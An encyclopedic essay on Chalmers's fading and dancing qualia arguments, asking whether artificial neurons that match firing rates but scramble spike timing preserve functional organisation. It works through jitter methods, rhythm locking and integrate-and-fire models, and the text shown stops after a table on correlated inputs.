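# Neuron replacement arguments when the replacements keep firing rates but scramble spike timing

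## Neuron replacement arguments and the level of detail they assume

Neuron replacement arguments are thought experiments about what consciousness depends on. A surgeon replaces a conscious person's neurons one at a time with artificial units that do the same job, and the person goes on talking and acting as before. If the person's experience would survive the whole series unchanged, then the material of a brain matters to experience only through its effect on how the brain's parts act on one another. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, set out the two best-known arguments of this kind. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the ache in a headache.) Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, tries to defeat one of them but still calls it perhaps the strongest argument that a conscious system need not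 be made of any particular material.

However, "the same job" can be defined in more or less detail. Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. An artificial unit might send its pulses when the original neuron would have, or it might send the right number of pulses at the wrong times. Whether Chalmers's arguments still apply to a brain full of units of the second kind depends on how much detail his idea of "the same organisation" includes, and he did not specify it that precisely.

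### Spikes, rates and timing

A neuron sends pulses called spikes, or action potentials, which last one to two milliseconds and are about 100 millivolts high. All the spikes of one neuron look much alike, so their shape carries no information. According to Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues in *Neuronal Dynamics*, the number and timing of the spikes are what matter. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it slightly raises or lowers the voltage of each receiving neuron. A single spike that raises the voltage does so by about one millivolt. The receiving neuron fires only when its voltage rises some 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, which Gerstner and colleagues estimate requires about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short time.

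A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it emits in a specified time window, the rate window T, divided by the window's length. Spike timing means when the spikes occur, including relative to other neurons' spikes. Synchrony is a pattern of relative timing in which different neurons spike within a few milliseconds of each other more often than expected from their rates.

Two neurons are enough to show the difference. Suppose each emits ten spikes in one second.

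| | Spike times (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 40, 130, 250, 310, 420, 555, 640, 730, 860, 950 |
| Neuron 2, aligned | 41, 131, 249, 312, 421, 554, 641, 732, 861, 949 |
| Neuron 2, scrambled | 85, 170, 205, 365, 480, 505, 690, 790, 810, 905 |

Every row has a rate of ten spikes per second, with exactly one spike in each 100-millisecond window. In the aligned case, all ten spikes of neuron 2 fall within two milliseconds of a spike of neuron 1. In the scrambled case, no spike of neuron 2 comes closer than 40 milliseconds to a spike of neuron 1. Two unrelated neurons firing at random at this rate would produce, on average, 0.4 coincidences within two milliseconds each second (ten spikes, each with a four-millisecond span around it, at ten spikes per second). A neuron that receives input from both neurons would get the same number of spikes in either case, but in the aligned case they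 would come in pairs.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much spike timing matters. Brette (2015), in *Philosophy of the Spike*, points out that a spike is a physical event with a time, while a rate is an average that someone computes from many spikes, over time, over a population of neurons or over repeated trials. The dispute is over whether these averages describe the brain's activity well enough to leave out the individual spikes. Showing that rates change with what an animal sees does not settle it, because blood oxygen in the visual cortex also changes with the orientation of a bar on a screen, and nobody takes blood oxygen for the basic element of the brain's computation. Brette described the question as unsettled, though he thinks the rate-based view has almost no support.

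A timing-preserving unit is an artificial neuron that reproduces the spikes of the neuron it replaces to within that neuron's own variability. A rate-only unit is one that matches the original neuron's firing rate over the window T but randomises the spike times within it. In the table, replacing neuron 2 with a rate-only unit could turn the aligned row into the scrambled one.

### Functional organisation and organisational invariance

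Chalmers's arguments defend a principle about functional organisation, which is roughly the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts. One specifies a functional organisation, on his definition, by giving three things:

1. a number of abstract components;
2. for each component, a number of possible states;
3. the dependency relations, which lay down how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on inputs to the system, and how the system's outputs depend on earlier component states.

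Under this definition, a physical system has the organisation if we can divide it into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, so that the causal relations among the parts match the specification. The definition doesn't specify what the parts are made of, so they could be neurons or, in principle, silicon chips.

A system has many functional organisations, because one can describe it coarsely or finely. The grain of a description is how finely it divides the system into parts, states and moments. Chalmers notes that at a very coarse grain, the brain's two hemispheres probably realise a simple organisation with two components. Two systems are functional isomorphs when they share their organisation at a given grain and are in corresponding states. Chalmers requires corresponding states because otherwise his sleeping twin would count as his isomorph, even though the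 twin does not share his experiences.

According to the principle of organisational invariance, any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough level of detail, has qualitatively identical experiences.

Chalmers meant the replacement series to break a stand-off with two groups of opponents. Some think that an isomorph might have no experience at all (absent qualia). Ned Block had argued that it would be bizarre if the population of China, organised to copy a brain, gave rise to a group mind, and Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had denied that water pipes copying a brain's activity would understand anything. Others accept that an isomorph would be conscious but think its experiences might differ, so that it sees blue where the original sees red (inverted qualia). Chalmers thought that exchanging intuitions about such cases could not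 settle the dispute, since it is no more obvious that a hundred billion neurons could give rise to consciousness than that a hundred billion people could.

### The fading qualia argument

In the first argument, a reductio, Chalmers assumes that absent qualia are possible and derives a consequence he finds hard to believe.

1. Suppose that a conscious person has a silicon isomorph, Robot, with no experience whatever. Both are in the same situation, at a noisy basketball game with players in bright red and yellow.
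2. Construct a series of systems from the person to Robot. In the first, a silicon chip replaces one neuron. It takes in electrical and chemical signals, computes, and gives out the appropriate electrical and chemical signals in turn. In the next, chips replace two neighbouring neurons and communicate digitally with each other. The replaced region grows until no neurons remain. Every system in the series has the same functional organisation as the person, and so the same behavioural dispositions, that is, everything it would do or say in any circumstances.
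3. The person has rich experience and Robot has none. Somewhere in the series, then, experience either stops all at once or fades away by degrees.
4. If it stops all at once, the replacement of a single neuron abolishes a whole field of experience. Someone could swap the neuron and the chip back and forth and make experience blink on and off. Such a break would be unlike anything in the known laws of nature, and its location in the series would be arbitrary. Chalmers sets the possibility aside as very implausible.
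5. If experience fades, there is a system about halfway along, Joe, who has some experience but not much. Where the person sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink. Where the person hears a roar, Joe hears a distant rumble.
6. Joe is an isomorph of the person, so he still exclaims over the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If a judgment is a matter of what goes on functionally in a system, he also judges that his experiences are vivid. He is rational, awake and attentive, and he is wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing.
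7. Conscious, rational beings whose minds are working properly are not, so far as anyone knows, wrong about their experience on this scale. It is more plausible that Joe's experience never faded, and that Robot is conscious too.

Chalmers's argument relies on function staying constant while experience supposedly fades. He acknowledges that experience also fades as a person falls asleep, but the person's functioning changes too, and drowsy people do not believe that they are wide awake and having intense sensations. He treats blindness denial similarly. Patients insist that they can see when they very likely have no visual experience, so massive error about one's own experience does occur. But their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, while Joe's work as well as the original person's.

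The same premise answers a suggestion from Searle's later book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. Searle imagined that the patient might notice the loss of sight, want to cry out, and hear their own voice calmly report a red object. The patient's beliefs about their experience would be true but would have no effect on their speech. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could constitute these new beliefs or the patient's horror, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before and the chips do what the missing neurons did. This is a good reply for a series of isomorphs, but it requires the processing to stay the same everywhere inside the head, which is a stronger condition than the patient saying the same things.

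### The dancing qualia argument

The fading argument does not rule out inverted qualia. If the person sees red and the isomorph sees blue, the systems between them might see various purples, and none of them would have to be wrong about how vivid or varied their experience is. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument.

1. Suppose that a person who is looking at an apple sees red and that the person's silicon isomorph sees blue.
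2. Construct the series between them as before, and consider the systems at which chips have replaced 10 per cent of the brain, 20 per cent, and so on. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable steps to join them. So some two neighbouring systems differ in at most a tenth of their make-up and yet have experiences different enough that one person who had both would notice the difference.
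3. For simplicity let those two systems be the person and a second system, Bill, who sees blue. They differ only in that Bill has a silicon circuit where the person has a small region of neurons.
4. Build a copy of Bill's silicon circuit and install it in the person's head as a backup. It receives the same inputs as the neural circuit, so its state keeps pace, but it does not yet affect the rest of the brain. The person presumably still sees red.
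5. Now flip a switch that disconnects the outputs of the neural circuit and connects those of the silicon one. The person is now physically like Bill, apart from an idle piece of neural tissue, and so must see blue. Flip the switch to and fro, and red and blue alternate before the person's eyes.
6. The person's functional organisation develops just as it would have done without the switch. The person therefore does not start, remark on anything, or form any new judgment that something has changed.
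7. A change from red to blue in the middle of the visual field, under full attention, would thus go unnoticed by a rational subject. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and concludes that isomorphs do not differ in this way.

Chalmers thinks the argument might still work with a figure of 20 or 25 per cent instead of one-tenth. At one half, we could reasonably suspect that the switch creates a new person, who would not be expected to notice a change. The argument also works against absent qualia, with experience alternating between vivid and faint. For that reason, Chalmers in 1995 thought it more powerful than the fading argument. Mogensen reports that by 2010 Chalmers considered the fading argument stronger.

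The scenario requires that flipping the switch make no difference to the rest of the brain. The two circuits must therefore operate by the same rules and be in corresponding states when the switch is flipped. To keep their states matched, Chalmers suggests leaving the inputs of both circuits connected the whole time.

### How fine is "fine enough"?

Both arguments concern systems with the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain, by which Chalmers means a level "fine enough to determine a system's behavioral dispositions". He says the neural level probably suffices in the brain, although a coarser one might also work. He uses the neural level for illustration and expects the arguments to generalise.

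So neurons have no special status in the principle. The standard is behavioural, and describing a system at the neural level is a likely way to meet it. Mogensen also reads the principle as requiring a description fine enough that any two systems sharing it have exactly the same behavioural capacities. He notes that one could imagine replacing pieces smaller than a neuron, and that replacing larger pieces might also preserve those capacities.

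Chalmers does not say whether "the neural level" includes spike times. The phrase implies one component for each neuron, but it leaves open how many states a neuron has and how long a moment lasts. If we describe each of the two neurons in the table as firing or not firing, and update every millisecond, the aligned and scrambled rows are different histories. If we instead describe each neuron by its number of spikes in the past 100 milliseconds, and update ten times a second, the two rows are the same history. Both descriptions have one component per neuron, so either could fairly be called "neural level". The coarser one may not count as an organisation, however, because the definition requires rules by which later states depend on earlier ones. If the brain's future depends on the spike times that the counts leave out, there may be no such rules.

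Some of Chalmers's wording favours the finer description. The chip performs "precisely the same local function as the neuron" and turns its results into the appropriate electrical and chemical outputs. A spike that arrives 40 milliseconds late does not seem appropriate. His treatment of glia, the brain's supporting cells, also suggests the finer description. He leaves them out for simplicity but says that if they turn out to play a non-trivial role, they will count as components and the surgeon will replace them too. By the same reasoning, spike timing would belong to the organisation if it played a non-trivial role.

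Other passages suggest that less detail is needed. One allows for a level of organisation coarser than the neural. Another, in a list of small loopholes in the dancing argument, discusses isomorphs that run much faster or slower than the original. Chalmers still counts these as isomorphs, so the length of an interval in milliseconds cannot be part of the organisation as he conceives it. But a brain that ran uniformly at half speed would keep the order of all its spikes and the proportions between all its intervals, and neurons that fired together would still fire together. Scrambling destroys these relations, so the passage on speed gives little support for counting a brain of rate-only units as an isomorph.

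Chalmers probably left the matter to neuroscience, perhaps without having this case in mind. If a person's behavioural dispositions depend on spike timing, a description in terms of firing rates is too coarse, and a brain of rate-only units is not an isomorph in the sense the principle requires. If those dispositions do not depend on timing at all, and workable rules can be stated for rates alone, the rate description could be detailed enough, and the principle would imply that the person's experience stays the same.

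In 1995, Chalmers named several earlier versions of the replacement scenario, among them Zenon Pylyshyn's in 1980, Steven Savitt's in 1982 and Thomas Cuda's in 1985. Replying to Searle, Pylyshyn imagined replacing brain cells with circuit chips that kept each cell's input-output function. He found it astonishing that, on Searle's view, the patient would go on talking as usual but stop meaning anything. He did not discuss how closely the timing of the chips' outputs had to match that of the cells.

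Searle considered a program that simulates the "actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses" of a Chinese speaker's brain. He replied that a man could reproduce that sequence by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, simulating the formal structure of the firings leaves out what matters about the brain, its causal power to produce mental states. A sequence specifies more than a rate because it includes the order of the firings, but it doesn't specify the intervals between them. Searle's argument didn't need that detail, because he thought that no formal structure, however detailed, would be enough.

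### What the arguments claim

Chalmers uses the fading and dancing qualia scenarios to argue that organisational invariance is plausible. He does not claim to prove it, and observes that in this field one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that there is only one conscious being. Someone can still reject organisational invariance by accepting fading or dancing qualia, but Chalmers considers both implausible. He grants that such cases are intelligible and may be logically possible. His claim is about what can happen under the actual laws of nature.

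The principle is also conditional, since it concerns what a functional isomorph would experience if there were one. Mogensen points out that one could accept it and still hold, as some philosophers suspect, that the laws of nature permit no isomorph of a conscious brain without neurons and glia. Searle had also suggested that silicon chips might slowly paralyse the patient, and others that no chip could compute what a neuron does. Chalmers replies that neither possibility counts against the principle, because neither involves an isomorph. Organisational invariance is compatible with a non-isomorphic brain having the original's experiences, different ones or none.

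## What a rate-only replacement unit keeps and what it loses

Saying that a replacement unit has "the right firing rate" does not fully specify it. Neuroscientists use "rate" in three senses, and a unit can match a neuron in one sense but not another. A full specification would also include the length of the rate window, how the unit scrambles its spikes, and where it gets the rate it reproduces.

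### Three meanings of rate

The three senses correspond to Brette's three kinds of average: over time, over trials and over neurons.

The average over time is the sense that defines a rate-only unit. It belongs to one neuron on one occasion.

A firing rate can also be an average over trials. An experimenter repeats a stimulus many times and estimates how likely the neuron is to fire at each moment. This gives a time-varying intensity, r(t), which can change very fast. Kessler, Carr and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical Relationship Between Two Measures of Spike Synchrony*, simulated auditory spike trains that averaged 200 spikes per second, with an intensity that rose and fell every two milliseconds. In the most tightly locked trains, nearly all spikes fell within a few tenths of a millisecond of the same point in the cycle. A unit that drew its spikes at random from this intensity would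 match only the rate, but its spikes would still be precisely timed to the sound. It would lose any coordination with other neurons beyond what their intensities share. Brette gives the example of two neurons that fire together within each trial. If we combine one neuron's spikes from one trial with the other's from a different trial, both intensities stay the same but the synchrony disappears.

A population rate is an average over neurons. If a hundred neurons each fire once within the same 5 milliseconds, the population rate over that window is 200 spikes per second per neuron. If each spike is then moved to a random time in the surrounding 50 milliseconds, about ten spikes remain in the original window and the rate there drops to about 20, although each neuron still fires once in the 50 milliseconds. If spikes were instead reassigned among the neurons without changing their times, the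 population rate would stay the same at every moment while the individual counts became wrong. A single unit can't match a population rate alone because that rate depends on the whole group.

### The length of the window

The phrase "same rate, different timing" has no definite meaning without a value for T, the length of the window in which spikes are counted, because a shorter T leaves less room for timing to differ. If T is one second, a unit can match the count and still put its spikes anywhere in that second. If T is one millisecond, each window holds at most one spike, so a unit that matches every count also matches every spike time to within a millisecond.

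*Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex* describes the closest published procedure to a rate-only unit. The procedure divides each neuron's recording into adjoining 20-millisecond windows and moves each spike independently to a random position in its own window, so the count in each window stays the same. On average, a spike moves by a third of the window's length. The table below applies the procedure with three window lengths, T, to a neuron that fires ten times a second. The last column gives the chance that a scrambled spike still lands within two milliseconds of a partner neuron's spike, if the two neurons' spikes coincided exactly before scrambling.

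| Window T | Average spikes per window | Average displacement | Still within 2 ms of partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.05 | 1.7 ms | 64% |
| 50 ms | 0.5 | 17 ms | 8% |
| 500 ms | 5 | 167 ms | 0.8% |

With T at 5 milliseconds, the unit can hardly be called rate-only. At 50 milliseconds it destroys most fine coincidences but still follows changes in firing rate that take a tenth of a second or more. At 500 milliseconds it also loses the difference between a burst at the start of the half-second and the same number of spikes spread evenly across it.

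How much information a long window discards depends on the brain area and on what one is trying to read from it. Researchers at Rice University recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice for 15 days. According to the university's *‘Rhythm beats volume’*, many neurons looked unreliable from day to day when judged by spike counts over seconds, but their preferences among images were stable when judged by millisecond timing. This shows what an experimenter can read from the spikes, but does not establish that the mouse's brain reads them the same way.

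The surgeon chooses T, which should not be confused with timescales that are properties of the brain. In *Contribution of spike timing to the neural code*, Panzeri, Engel and Celotto (2026) distinguish several of these, including the encoding window, which is the period containing the informative spikes, and the encoding timescale, which is the coarsest resolution that preserves the spikes' information. A neuron might have an encoding window of 200 milliseconds and an encoding timescale of 10 milliseconds. A replacement unit with a T of 5 milliseconds would then lose little or none of the information, while a unit with a T of 200 milliseconds could lose a great deal of it, even though its T matches the encoding window.

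### Ways to scramble the spikes

Neuroscientists already scramble spike times in copies of recordings to test whether a pattern in the original could be due to chance. These copies, called surrogate data, lack fine timing but keep as much else as possible. If the pattern is much rarer in the copies, chance is a poor explanation. Stella, Bouss and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Surrogates to Evaluate Precisely Timed Higher-Order Spike Correlations*, compared six methods of making surrogates on simulated spike trains and on recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. They found that none of the methods removes fine timing without also changing other features of the data.

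The simplest method is independent jitter, which shifts each spike by its own small random amount. Stella and colleagues typically allow shifts of up to 15 to 25 milliseconds in either direction. According to *A novel, jitter-based method for detecting and measuring spike synchrony*, jitter destroys coincidences on timescales shorter than its full width but preserves slower changes in rate.

Jitter also makes a regular neuron fire less regularly. If one spike moves by ε₁ and the next by ε₂, the interval between them changes by ε₂ − ε₁, so jitter with standard deviation σ adds 2σ² to the variance of the intervals. For a neuron that fires 50 times a second, with intervals that average 20 milliseconds and have a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds, jitter of 5 milliseconds raises the standard deviation to about 8 milliseconds. Jitter also makes neighbouring intervals depend on each other, since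 a spike that moves later lengthens the interval before it and shortens the one after. Neiman, Russell and Rowe (2011), in *Identifying Temporal Codes in Spontaneously Active Sensory Neurons*, calculated that the correlation between neighbouring intervals approaches −0.5 as the jitter grows, even if the original intervals were unrelated.

Independent jitter can also degrade the rate signal. Neiman and colleagues modelled a very regular neuron that fired 100 times a second and carried information only through slow changes in its rate. Jitter of one millisecond significantly reduced the information they could recover. When firing is this regular, the spikes follow the rate closely, so small random shifts add noise to the signal. Some shifts also move spikes from one time window into another. Neiman and colleagues concluded that losing information under jitter does not by itself show that a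 neuron uses a timing code.

Redrawing or shuffling spikes inside fixed windows avoids the problem at the edges, because no spike can leave its window, but it can distort sudden rate changes in a different way. When Stella and colleagues shuffled a train whose rate jumped from 10 to 80 spikes per second, the jump became two steps with a false plateau between them. Independent jitter turned the same jump into a ramp that began 25 milliseconds early and ended 25 milliseconds late.

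A third option is to replace the spikes with new ones drawn from a Poisson process, in which spikes occur independently at a given intensity. The counts then match only on average. If the neuron fired ten spikes, the unit's count will typically be off by about three. Whether the unit preserves the timing depends on how sharply the intensity varies, as the auditory example showed.

Another method, recommended by Stella and colleagues, shifts each neuron's entire spike train by a single random amount, drawn separately for each neuron and each trial. This keeps every interval within a train intact and disrupts only the timing relations between neurons. If a whole group of neurons gets the same shift, the relations within the group also survive. Every spike in the group then occurs at the wrong time, but only the group's timing relative to the rest of the brain has changed.

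| Method | Mean rate | Regularity of intervals | Firing order across neurons | Pairwise synchrony | Locking to a rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent jitter | Kept | Reduced in regular neurons | Lost for spikes close together | Lost at scales finer than the jitter | Weakened, more at high frequencies |
| Redrawing within windows T | Kept exactly in each window | Reduced in regular neurons | Kept between windows, lost within them | Lost at scales finer than T | Lost once T spans a whole cycle |
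| Poisson redraw, same intensity | Kept on average | Lost | Kept only where the intensities separate the spikes | Only what shared intensities produce | Kept if the intensity follows the rhythm |
| Separate shift for each neuron | Kept | Kept | Lost for spikes close together | Lost | Strength kept, phase changed |
| One shift for a whole group | Kept | Kept | Kept within the group | Kept within the group | Strength kept, phase changed |

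The two rows on shifts assume that each shift stays fixed. If a neuron's shift changed from moment to moment, its locking to an outside rhythm would weaken too.

"Close together" in the column on firing order is a matter of degree. If two neurons fire 10 milliseconds apart and each spike gets independent Gaussian jitter with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, the spikes swap order about 8 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 10 milliseconds, this rises to about 24 per cent.

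After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for a millisecond or two, which also constrains a physical unit but not a computer file. Simple jitter can violate this limit by putting two spikes almost on top of each other, so Stella and colleagues tested a version that keeps a minimum gap and never lets a spike pass its neighbours. But this limits how far spikes can move, and at 100 spikes per second almost half stayed in their original time bin. A unit that keeps a neuron's recovery time may therefore scramble spike timing less than its nominal jitter suggests, especially when it fires fast.

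### How much locking to a rhythm survives

Many neurons fire preferentially at a particular phase of a rhythm, either in a stimulus or in the brain's own activity. The loss of this locking is the easiest to calculate. The usual measure is vector strength. Imagine a clock hand that goes round once per cycle, and for each spike draw an arrow of length one in the direction of the hand. The vector strength R is the length of the average arrow. It is 1 if every spike falls at the same phase and 0 if the spikes are spread evenly round the cycle. For N spikes at times t₁ to t_N and a rhythm of frequency f,

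R = | (1/N) Σ exp(2πi f t_j) |

Now shift each spike by an independent random amount ε with a Gaussian distribution, mean zero and standard deviation σ. A shift of ε turns the spike's arrow through an angle of 2πfε. Turns in either direction are equally likely, so their sideways parts cancel on average, and what remains of each arrow along its original direction is the average of cos(2πfε). For a Gaussian variable this average equals exp(−(2πf)²σ²/2). Every arrow shrinks by the same factor on average, so for a long spike train the vector strength does too:

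R after = R before × exp(−2π²f²σ²)

Kempter, Gerstner and colleagues (1998), in *Extracting Oscillations*, give the same expression for spikes that would be perfectly locked without the jitter. (They write T for the period of the rhythm, 1/f, which is not the rate window.)

The fraction of locking that remains depends only on the product of the frequency f and the jitter σ. It falls to half when the jitter is about 19 per cent of a cycle, which is 4.7 milliseconds at 40 cycles per second (40 Hz) and 23 milliseconds at 8 Hz. At 40 Hz, jitter of 5 milliseconds leaves about 45 per cent of the locking, and 10 milliseconds leaves about 4 per cent. At 8 Hz, 10 milliseconds leaves about 88 per cent.

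When two neurons lock to the same rhythm, their tendency to fire together at that rhythm depends on the product of their vector strengths. Replacing one of them with a unit that has 5 milliseconds of jitter leaves 45 per cent of their shared 40 Hz pattern, and replacing both leaves about 21 per cent. Early in a replacement series most affected pairs still have one original neuron, and later most have none, so a given pair's shared pattern weakens in two stages.

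The corresponding factor for spikes redrawn within windows of length T, averaged over where the windows fall relative to the rhythm, is (sin(πfT)/(πfT))². A T of 5 milliseconds leaves 88 per cent of the locking at 40 Hz and 99 per cent at 8 Hz. A T of 50 milliseconds leaves none at 40 Hz, because the window spans exactly two cycles and a redrawn spike is equally likely to land at any phase, but it leaves 57 per cent at 8 Hz. A T of 500 milliseconds leaves none at either frequency. A rate-only unit can therefore eliminate a fast rhythm while preserving much of a slow one, so a claim that such units "remove synchrony" needs to specify both T and the frequency.

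### The neuron's own variability as the benchmark

The definition of a timing-preserving unit allows for the neuron's own variability. A neuron that receives the same input twice spikes at slightly different times, so even the original neuron would fail a stricter standard.

That benchmark varies greatly, even for one cell. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into neurons in slices of rat cortex, with the cells' synaptic inputs largely blocked. Under a constant current lasting 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike varied by 0.6 milliseconds between trials, but that of the last spike varied by 31 milliseconds. The number of spikes hardly changed, so in that condition the neuron itself behaved rather like a rate-only unit. When the current fluctuated as natural input does, the same kinds of cell repeated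 their spikes to within one or two milliseconds, and in the best cases to within less than one.

The stricter figure seems right for most of the cortex, because neurons in a living brain receive fluctuating input. The slice experiment bypassed the synapses, so synaptic noise could loosen the figure, though Brette cites evidence that synapses and dendrites add little noise. By this standard, a unit with a T of 5 milliseconds is near the limit, and one with a T of 50 milliseconds is far outside it.

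The benchmark also differs between kinds of neuron. Russo, Stanley and Najafi (2025), in *Spike reliability is cell type specific and shapes excitation and inhibition*, analysed 1,851 mouse and human cortical neurons that had received repeated fluctuating currents. Inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin repeated their spikes more precisely than excitatory neurons did, and human neurons were less precise overall than mouse neurons. Hearing requires much finer timing. For neurons in the cochlear nucleus, the first station for sound in the brain, *Synaptic input variation enhances rate coding at the expense of temporal precision* reports vector strengths of up to 0.86 at 350 Hz and 0.61 at 1,000 Hz. If the scatter in spike times is Gaussian, inverting the attenuation formula gives a scatter of about 0.25 and 0.16 milliseconds, respectively. A unit with a T of 5 milliseconds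 would destroy this locking.

One could measure the benchmark for each neuron before replacing it, using the method in *Texture is encoded in precise temporal spiking patterns in primate somatosensory cortex*. The method takes a neuron's response to one presentation of a texture, makes copies with jitter levels from 0.1 to 200 milliseconds, and adds or removes spikes so that the counts match the real responses. The neuron's own precision is estimated as the jitter level at which the copies differ from one another as much as the real responses do.

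However, the neuron's input has to stay the same across repetitions, and repeating a stimulus to an awake animal does not keep it the same. Brette stresses that a neuron's response to the same picture varies largely because the rest of the brain is in a different state each time, and that in the visual cortex the activity of neighbouring neurons predicts much of the variation. If the surgeon treated all of this variation as noise, the replacement would be allowed errors that the neuron never makes, such as failing to respond to changes in its input.

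### Local and yoked units

Surrogate methods rework a finished recording, but a unit in a working brain has to scramble spikes as it goes, which is harder. At the start of a 500-millisecond window, the number of spikes the neuron would have fired by the end is not yet determined, because it depends on input that has not arrived. The unit could wait until the window closes and emit the right number of spikes in the next one. This would match the count exactly but delay spikes by an average of one window length, T, so a signal passing through ten such units in a row would take about five seconds. The unit could instead estimate the rate from recent input and draw spikes at that rate, which avoids most of the delay but matches the counts only on average.

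In either case the unit needs a rate to reproduce, and it could get one from two sources. A local unit computes the rate from its current input. In the more generous design, it takes in the actual incoming spikes, works out how the neuron would have responded, and scrambles only its output. A cruder local unit would use only the rates of its inputs. It would rely on the assumption that a neuron's rate depends on the rates of its inputs and not on their particular spikes, which Brette considers the really problematic postulate of the rate-based view.

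A local unit fires at the rate the neuron would have if given the same input, but scrambles the timing of its spikes. That input may differ from what the neuron would have received in an intact brain. If scrambled spikes change how often other neurons fire, those changes can travel back to the unit through the brain's loops. Its rate can then drift from the rate the original neuron would have had, even though the unit is working as designed.

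A yoked unit prevents the drift by copying the rate the neuron would have had if the surgeon had replaced nothing. Experimenters can do something similar in a simulation. In *Task success in trained spiking neural network models*, the experimenters jittered the recorded spikes of a trained artificial network by up to 5 milliseconds and fed them to the network's output layer. The spikes came from a run that had already taken place without jitter, so every unit had its undisturbed rate by construction. (The network's performance still got worse.)

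A surgeon replacing neurons in a living patient has no undisturbed run of the brain from which to copy firing rates. The unit's inputs come from the altered brain, so no measurement of them can show what the intact brain would have been doing. The surgeon would need to run a model of the whole intact brain alongside the real one, and the model would have to preserve spike timing if timing affects the rates. The model would also need the sensory input that the intact person would have received. If the patient looked left when the intact person would have looked right, someone would have to supply the model with the view on the right.

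Even a very good model might not let a yoked unit copy the true rates. Brette discusses evidence that networks of neurons are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their state grow quickly. If so, a model with the slightest error, or with different random events in its synapses, would soon diverge from what the patient's brain would have done, even if the modeled activity was something that brain could have produced. The model would have to be accurate down to those random events.

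The more basic problem is that a yoked unit, unlike Chalmers's chip, does not respond to signals from the neurons connected to it. Its rate comes from the model, so its output would not change if a surgeon stimulated or cut the fibres leading into it. The dependency relations that make up a functional organisation therefore no longer run through the patient's brain. A brain made entirely of yoked units could reproduce the intact brain's whole history of firing rates without any unit responding to another.

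## How scrambled spikes affect the neurons that receive them

Whether a rate-only unit changes how its neighbours fire depends on how they add up their inputs, especially how quickly the effect of each spike fades.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

The simplest standard model of a receiving neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Its voltage V, measured from the resting level, obeys

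dV/dt = −V/τ + I(t)

Here I(t) is the input, and τ is the membrane time constant, the time in which the voltage V decays to about 37 per cent of its value without input. When V reaches a threshold, the cell fires and V drops back. *Noise Suppression and Surplus Synchrony by Coincidence Detection* uses a version in which each excitatory spike makes V jump up by a fixed amount and each inhibitory spike makes it jump down.

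Suppose that 40 neurons each send one spike to a cell, and each spike raises the cell's voltage by 0.5 millivolts. The cell has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. These numbers are round but realistic. In *Theory of input spike auto- and cross-correlations*, Moreno-Bote, Renart and Parga (2007) put the effect of one spike at between 0.1 and 1 millivolt.

If all 40 spikes arrive within one millisecond, they add up to about 19 millivolts and the cell fires. If they arrive evenly over 100 milliseconds, one comes every 2.5 milliseconds and the voltage leaks away almost as fast as it builds up. It stays near 2 millivolts, and the cell does not fire. For spikes spread evenly over W milliseconds, the voltage peaks at about

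20 mV × (τ/W) × (1 − exp(−W/τ))

This exceeds 15 millivolts only if W is less than about 6 milliseconds.

Suppose the 40 neurons normally fire together and a surgeon replaces all of them with rate-only units. If the rate window T is 5 milliseconds, the spikes still arrive close enough together to raise the voltage to nearly 16 millivolts, and the cell usually fires. If T is 50 milliseconds, the voltage stays around 4 millivolts and the cell doesn't fire, even though every unit has sent its one spike.

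The leak causes this difference. A cell without a leak would be a perfect integrator, according to a textbook chapter from the Gershman Lab. The 40 spikes would add up to 20 millivolts no matter when they arrived, so the cell would in effect count its inputs.

### A neuron kept close to threshold

Neurons in a living brain usually receive thousands of excitatory and inhibitory spikes a second. This input keeps their voltage below threshold, and they fire when a chance fluctuation carries it across. Neuroscientists call such neurons fluctuation-driven. Brette's earlier paper *Computing with Neural Synchrony* cites recordings from the auditory, visual, touch and frontal cortex in which the voltage is usually well below threshold, as expected if most neurons there are fluctuation-driven.

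A fluctuation-driven cell is sensitive to the variance of its total input as well as to the mean. Take N inputs whose spike counts over a short interval each have variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the sum is the N individual variances plus a covariance of ρv for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs:

variance of total input = Nv × [1 + (N−1)ρ]

The mean does not depend on the correlation ρ. With 1,000 inputs and ρ = 0.01, the variance is about eleven times what it would be if the inputs were independent.

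Moreno, de la Rocha and colleagues (2002), in *Response of Spiking Neurons to Correlated Inputs*, worked out what this does to the output of an integrate-and-fire cell. When correlated spikes coincide exactly, the cell fires as if its inputs were independent but had the larger variance. If m is the mean voltage the input would produce without a threshold and s is the standard deviation of its fluctuations, then, leaving out the recovery time after each spike,

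1/rate = τ√π ∫ exp(t²)(1 + erf t) dt

with the integral running from −m/(s√2) to (threshold − m)/(s√2), for a cell that resets to rest.

The table applies this formula to the cell described above, with 1,000 inputs that each fire five times a second. Alone, these inputs would hold the mean voltage 10 millivolts above threshold. In the fluctuation-driven case, a steady inhibitory current pulls the mean down to 5 millivolts below threshold. The values in the table are again illustrative, not measured.

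| Correlation ρ | Input variance | Output rate, mean 5 mV below threshold | Output rate, mean 10 mV above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | 8 per second | 112 per second |
| 0.001 | × 2 | 17 per second | 115 per second |
| 0.01 | × 11 | 49 per second | 132 per second |

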